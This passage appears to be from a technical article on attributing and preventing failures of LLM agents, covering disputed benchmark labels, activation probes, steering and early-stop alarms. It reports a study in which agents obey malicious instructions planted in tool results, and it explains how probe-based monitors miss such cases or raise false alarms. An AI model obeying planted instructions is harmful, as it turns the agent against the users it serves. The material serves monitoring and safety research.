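That is 0.39 when $n$ is 3, larger than the difference of 0.30, and 0.15 when $n$ is 20. A few successful reruns are much stronger evidence when the agent nearly always fails from the suspect step.

The edit also has to correct the suspected error without otherwise steering the agent. In the shop, the operator could change the false note back to "20 boxes due Friday" and see whether the agent still orders from a second supplier. Adding "do not order any more crisps" would stop the duplicate order whatever had caused it, so it may be a useful repair but gives little evidence about the cause. Similarly, *AgentDebug* reports that feedback from its diagnoses raised task success by 26% in relative terms, but the feedback may have helped even where the diagnoses were wrong.

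### When annotators disagree

The accuracy scores are all calculated as if the human labels were right. According to Ma and colleagues, Who&When's annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases and initially disagreed on about 20%. They settled their disagreements by discussion, which gave each case a single label even if the cause was still unclear.

Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 GAIA cases in Who&When themselves and found the label uncertain in 14. Nine of these runs contained several separate attempts, each with errors of its own. In five, two agents shared the blame. In one of those, the coordinator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven cases, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

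Models did much better on the other 15 cases. GPT-5 named the labelled step 53% of the time on these and 7% of the time on the uncertain ones, compared with 44% and 24% for GPT-4o. The true effect may be smaller, because the team noticed the problem while comparing models' answers with the labels and may have been more likely to doubt a label when the two differed. Even so, an answer marked wrong on this benchmark is sometimes as defensible as the official one.

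Barke and colleagues report much closer agreement. Three annotators labelled the same 30 runs, and their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 out of 1. This seems to describe agreement on the category of failure, though, and annotators who agree that an agent misinterpreted a tool's output could still disagree about which step caused the failure.

### Failures with more than one cause

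Even perfect annotators would have trouble choosing one cause when a run contains several errors that matter. In the example of the misread web page, correcting the misreading, the false note or the order from the second supplier could have prevented the surplus. If annotators choose the earliest of these steps, the cause is the misreading, but the operator might find it easier to stop the agent from saving conclusions without evidence.

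The opposite problem arises when either of two errors is enough to make the run fail. Suppose the agent orders crisps twice and also sends the weekend's juice to the wrong address. Correcting either error leaves the other, so the run still fails and $\Delta_t$ is zero for each step. Under a literal reading of the counterfactual definition, the failure then has no cause.

The operator can correct errors in combination, but the number of tests grows quickly. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, or nearly seven per run. Testing seven suspect steps one at a time and then in pairs takes 28 different edits. With 20 reruns per edit, one failed task needs 560 reruns. A language model's guess at the likely cause can be useful even when it is often wrong, because it shortens the list of steps to test.

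## Can a model's activations reveal or prevent a failure?

Zheng and colleagues used probes to diagnose runs that had already failed. A probe on the agent's own model can work during the run, because the model computes the relevant activations before it chooses an action. If a probe indicated on Thursday morning that the shop's agent was about to place an unnecessary order, the scaffold could hold the order, or the operator could steer the model away from it.

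### How to build a failure probe

Building a failure probe takes five steps:

1. **Label the steps of many runs.** For the shop, a person would mark each order as sound or needless.
2. **Choose a token position.** The last token of the prompt gives the earliest warning. A later position, after the model has started to write, usually carries more information but leaves less time to act on it.
3. **Choose a layer.** Researchers usually try every layer and keep the one that does best on a set of development runs.
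4. **Train a linear classifier.** Like Zheng and colleagues' probes, it scores a step by a weighted sum of the activations at that layer and position.
5. **Test it on unseen runs.** Steps from the same run share a task and much of their text, so a probe tested on runs from its own training data could do well just by recognising them.

Researchers usually report the AUC, another name for AUROC, which here measures how often the probe scores a failing step above a sound one.

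### Web agents that name missing elements

Aghzal and colleagues built probes of this kind for an agent that browsed live websites using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The agent took at most ten steps per task. At each step, the scaffold gave the model a list of the actions possible on the page and an instruction to choose only from it. Across 300 runs, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them named an element that wasn't in the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's website, the agent tried to type into an unlisted search box, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

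The invented elements often had names such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". When the team decoded the model's intermediate layers into words, the later layers converged on these general labels, and the Chinese word for "search" often appeared before the English one. The model seems to have chosen a strategy that was sensible for websites in general but wasn't possible on this page.

The team trained probes on 1,433 actions, used 282 for development and tested on 356, with no episode in more than one group. A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80. Probes at two later positions, where the model starts to name an element, scored higher. By then the model had written a sentence of reasoning and chosen between clicking and typing, so these probes may partly reflect that text.

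The probes predict invented actions fairly well before the model starts to write, with an AUC of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model has already committed to the action by then, but the AUC shows only that the error is predictable. It may be predictable because some pages are harder than others. The prompt also included up to three earlier steps with a verdict on each, so a probe could rely on the fact that an agent that has just failed will probably fail again. The paper doesn't compare the probes with a predictor that uses only this kind of information.

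To steer the model, the team added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\hat{v}, \qquad \hat{v} = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma\rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the probe's weights, $\sigma$ the spread of each activation in the training data and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The minus sign moves the activations away from failure. At the best setting, steering fixed 85% of the invented actions and broke 7% of the valid ones, using a probe at the point where the model starts to name an element. Steering with the early probe, which had an AUC of 0.80, fixed only 41.5% and broke 10.8%.

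The percentages are consistent with a test on 41 invented and 129 valid actions. If so, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 72% to 93% for the share fixed and 4% to 13% for the share broken. The setting was also the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so it probably looks slightly better than it is.

A "fixed" action names an element in the list, but not necessarily the right one, and the paper doesn't report whether steering helped the agent finish more tasks. For this error, the scaffold can more simply check each action's element against the list and ask the model again if the element isn't there. Steering would be more useful against mistakes that code can't easily detect.

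A small change to the prompt weakened both the probes and the steering. When the team changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, the same steering fixed 58.1% of the invented actions and still broke 7.0% of the valid ones. The probe's direction therefore depends partly on how the scaffold presents the actions, so a developer who reformats a prompt could weaken the safeguard without noticing. Other changes may be less damaging. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studied errors in tool calls, reports that probes on middle layers also detected kinds of error absent from their training data.

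### When steering adds more errors than it removes

Suppose that the operator steers every step. Let $e$ be the error rate without steering, $f$ the share of errors that steering fixes and $b$ the share of valid actions it breaks. The new error rate is

$$e' = e(1-f) + (1-e)\,b.$$

With $f$ at 85% and $b$ at 7%, an error rate of 32.6% falls to about 9.6%. But an agent that starts with an error rate of 5% ends up at about 7.4%, because it has many more valid actions to break than errors to fix. Steering reduces errors only if

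$$e > \frac{b}{f+b},$$

which here is about 7.6%. The calculation assumes that both rates carry over to the other agent. They may not, since the errors of a more reliable agent could be harder to fix and its valid actions harder to break.

The break-even point depends heavily on how strongly the operator steers. These are the results for the best probe:

| Strength, $\alpha$ | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Break-even error rate |
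|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | 38.2% |
| 80 | 0% | 96.9% | Never helps |

A strength of 20 looks like a better choice than the headline setting of 40. It would lower an error rate of 32.6% to about 10.0%, almost as low as with a strength of 40, and would still lower an error rate of 5% to 4.2%.

The operator could also steer only the steps that a probe flags, though Aghzal and colleagues didn't test this combination. Suppose a probe flags 70% of invented actions and 25% of valid ones, roughly what an AUC of 0.80 allows, and that flagged actions respond to steering like any others. At a strength of 40, an error rate of 5% would then fall to about 3.7%. A rate of 32.6% would fall only to 14.4%, because the operator wouldn't steer the steps where the probe missed an error.

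Correcting an agent in words also helps only if it rescues more runs than it ruins, so even a good failure predictor doesn't help much if the agent reacts badly to correction. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read an agent's run and predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the context. On HotpotQA questions, even the best version of this cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5%. On ALFWorld, with an agent built on Qwen-3-8B, the interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so they could help only if the agent failed more than about 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, and in the full test the best version raised its success rate slightly,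 from 5.8% to 8.6%.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a method in which a probe predicts whether the agent needs a tool, and the software then writes the beginning of the model's reply to match that prediction. The paper reports that this method balanced accuracy and efficiency better than prompting the model or asking it to reason first.

### Why circuits are hard to find in agents

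Steering can work even if nobody knows how the model produces the error. In circuit analysis, researchers try to explain the error by identifying a circuit, a set of components inside the model that together carry out a recognisable computation. A common method is activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in one detail. For example, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a question about location changes the answer from Paris to Rome. Researchers run the model on both prompts, copy activations from one run into the other a few at a time, and see which ones change the answer.

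Aghzal and colleagues found that the computation behind the invented web elements was spread over many components. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Disturbing a single head or network usually had little effect. Amplifying one network's output tenfold could produce invalid actions, but in one case the result was a meaningless string of digits, unlike the agent's usual "Search make, model, or keyword". The best of more than 40 combinations of adjustments tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of three networks. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Applied to every step, it would lower an error rate of 32.6% to only 31.3%.

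Scaling whole components up or down is crude, so the low fix rate doesn't rule out a circuit. Steering's success suggests that the result of the computation lies largely along one direction in the activations, even though many components contribute to it.

The part of the input that affected the model's choice also varied from step to step. Scrambling the activations for the list of actions often changed the choice. But in about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier in the run, and the model could recover the element's name from the history.

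Researchers studying a running agent also have no fixed input to work with, because the context grows and the page changes after each action. A component that copies a label from the list at the second step may therefore do something different at the seventh.

Patching needs a matched pair of runs, one valid and one invalid, which live websites don't supply. The team tried to make pairs by deleting the action that the agent had correctly chosen and running the model again. Only 38% of these deletions led the model to invent an action. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in 28% of cases, and the two runs were often on quite different pages.

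The lack of matched runs is a bigger problem for explaining a whole run than for explaining one step. In the 38% of cases where the deletion caused an error, the two prompts differ by only one list entry, which is close to what patching requires. Researchers can also build as many pairs as they need in an artificial environment, as Luo and colleagues did with their grid maps. It is harder to show that a circuit found there also operates on a real website.

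Aghzal and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features. The features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly raised the probability of unrelated words. This autoencoder had learned its features from ordinary text, which may contain few examples of a model choosing actions.

### Following success and failure through a run

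Unlike naming an invented element, many mistakes can be judged only by what happens later. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, therefore labelled each step by how well the agent was likely to do from there. They trained Llama-2-7B, an old and fairly small model, on expert demonstrations from ALFWorld and from ScienceWorld, a text-based set of simple science experiments. From each step, they ran the agent to the end of the task several times and averaged the final rewards to get a step reward, $r_t$.

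They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method for deciding whether a new case fits a set of known ones. It compares $r_t$ with the rewards of successful steps from a separate calibration set:

$$p_s = \frac{1 + \text{number of successful steps with rewards no higher than } r_t}{1 + \text{number of successful steps}}.$$

Suppose that $r_t$ is 0.2 and that only 3 of 99 successful steps had a reward that low. Then $p_s$ is 4/100, or 0.04, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the step doesn't look successful. The method then compares the step with failing steps in the same way, and labels it a failure if it fits those. If new steps resemble the calibration steps, the method mislabels at most 10% of successful steps as failures and at most 10% of failing steps as successes.

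A step that fits both groups, or neither, gets no label. The labeled steps were therefore mostly clear cases, which probably made the probes' task easier than it would be in a working agent.

Kaur and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each step of the run. On ScienceWorld, the probes were right 83% to 100% of the time on familiar kinds of task and 73% to 100% on new ones, apart from one result of 50%. On ALFWorld, accuracy was 95% at the second step and between 60% and 90% from the third to the tenth. The team suggests that ALFWorld was harder because it gives a reward only at the end, while ScienceWorld also rewards partial progress.

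These results support the claim that activations differ between success and failure, but they are too coarse to show how the difference develops. The ALFWorld scores are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with testing each probe on only 20 steps. The 50% result could come from as few as two steps.

Steering had a much smaller effect on ScienceWorld than in the web study. A single push towards the "success" direction at the third step raised performance by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for sampling several attempts and keeping the best, and 4.2% and 6.8% for two methods of further training. The paper calls steering competitive because it uses far fewer resources, but also describes the result as preliminary.

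### Near-perfect detection, little correction

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found an even wider gap between detecting an error in a model's activations and fixing it. Each case was a single prompt describing a patient, not an agent task, and the model had to recognise any urgent danger in one reply. Of the 400 cases, 144 contained a hazard. Qwen2.5-7B caught 65 of these (45.1%), while a probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

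The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour, which it gets by subtracting 45.1%, the share of hazards caught at one cutoff, from the probe's AUROC. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above safe ones across all cutoffs. The probe may also have relied partly on who wrote each case. Of the 200 cases written by physicians, 132 contained hazards, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages, so a probe that only told the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The remaining gap is probably still large, but part of it may come from scoring, because the team searched the model's replies for keywords and could have missed warnings that were worded differently.

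The team then tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting named medical concepts in Steerling-8B, a model built around them | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching activations at one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Strong steering towards correct detections | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

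The last three methods used Qwen2.5-7B. The best of them would raise the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 out of 144. Adjusting the medical concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones, which fixed 26 cases and lost 29.

It isn't clear why steering fixed 85% of errors on websites and only 24% in the medical study. Both studies used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so model size doesn't explain the difference. The tasks may explain it. Naming an element is a narrow choice made within a few tokens, and the correct options are in the prompt. A medical reply can run to 300 tokens, and steering has to keep working throughout.

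### Turning a score into an alarm

An operator who can't steer a failing run can still stop it. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the agent's activations at each of the first six rounds and ended the run if the score passed a threshold. For each combination of model and task, they set the thresholds so that the six checks together stopped only about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. In TextCraft, a crafting game, a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B predicted the final outcome after the first round with an AUC of 0.86, and stopping early saved 60.2% of the tokens. The smallest saving across the six combinations was 24.7%.

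The activations were more useful than simple behavioural signs, such as the number of error messages so far. With the survival target raised to 95%, probes on the same TextCraft agent saved 42.2% of tokens, while the behavioural signs saved 24.8%. A language model that read the whole transcript might narrow this difference.

A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting hard tasks rather than mistakes. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested predictors that read the first part of a coding agent's run. These had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how other models did on the same task reached 0.92. The predictors were text-based, but an activation probe could also rely on task difficulty. Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on unseen tasks, which prevents a probe from memorising tasks but not from detecting that a task is difficult. This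 matters little if the aim is to save tokens, but it does matter if the operator wants to know what went wrong or whether to try the same task again.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose a probe scores 100 safe steps and 10 dangerous ones. Six safe steps score highest, the ten dangerous steps score next, and the other 94 safe steps score lowest. The AUC is 0.94. But an operator who tolerates at most five false alarms has to set the threshold above every dangerous step, so the alarm catches none of them.

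In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicted whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out malicious instructions planted in tool results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Other probes, set for 10% false alarms, raised false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases on new data.

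False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks every step. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a ten-step run with no failure will set off at least one alarm about 40% of the time. Gao calculates that the operator needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%. If each day counts as one case, the shop would need about two months of daily runs without a bad order.

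As Gao points out, a model's activations are computed entirely from its input, so they can't contain information that the input lacks. If the scaffold didn't retrieve the note of Tuesday's order, no probe of Thursday's activations can reveal that the order exists. Those activations would probably look like the ones on any morning when the agent should place an order. A probe has a better chance of detecting the failure when the model misreads the order's status, or understands it and reorders anyway.

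### Who can read the activations?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read its activations. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can extract them from selected layers while the model runs. According to Ruan and colleagues, the documented method writes them to shared storage and requires the operator to switch off a feature that processes long prompts in pieces. They measured savings only in tokens, so it is unknown how much time or money the monitoring itself takes.

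Storage is manageable if the operator keeps only the activations the probe uses. Qwen2.5-7B produces 3,584 numbers per token in each of its 28 layers. At two bytes per number, saving everything for a context of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes, while saving one layer at one token takes about 7 kilobytes. The operator can also compute the activations later instead of logging them, by running the same model over the stored text, as Ruan and colleagues did. This is another reason to record the exact context and model version.

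Customers of a hosted model usually receive only text, and sometimes token probabilities, so a probe on its activations has to come from the developer. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how to train probes on stored activations with much less hardware than it takes to run a production Gemini model. One set of long inputs was too large for a single machine, so the team spread the evaluation over many. The paper shows that a large developer can build such probes, but it does not test whether they catch a working agent's mistakes.

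Most of the evidence on agents comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which make many mistakes that a current commercial model would not. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* found that a probe's effectiveness varied with the model's size and post-training. An operator therefore can't assume that results from a small model apply to a larger one, or that a probe will keep working after a model update.

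An operator with no access to the agent's activations can run its transcript through an open-weight model and apply a probe to that model's activations. The probe can help judge whether the text shows an error, as Zheng and colleagues' probes did for finished traces. But it can't detect anything that the agent's model represented internally if it doesn't appear in the transcript.
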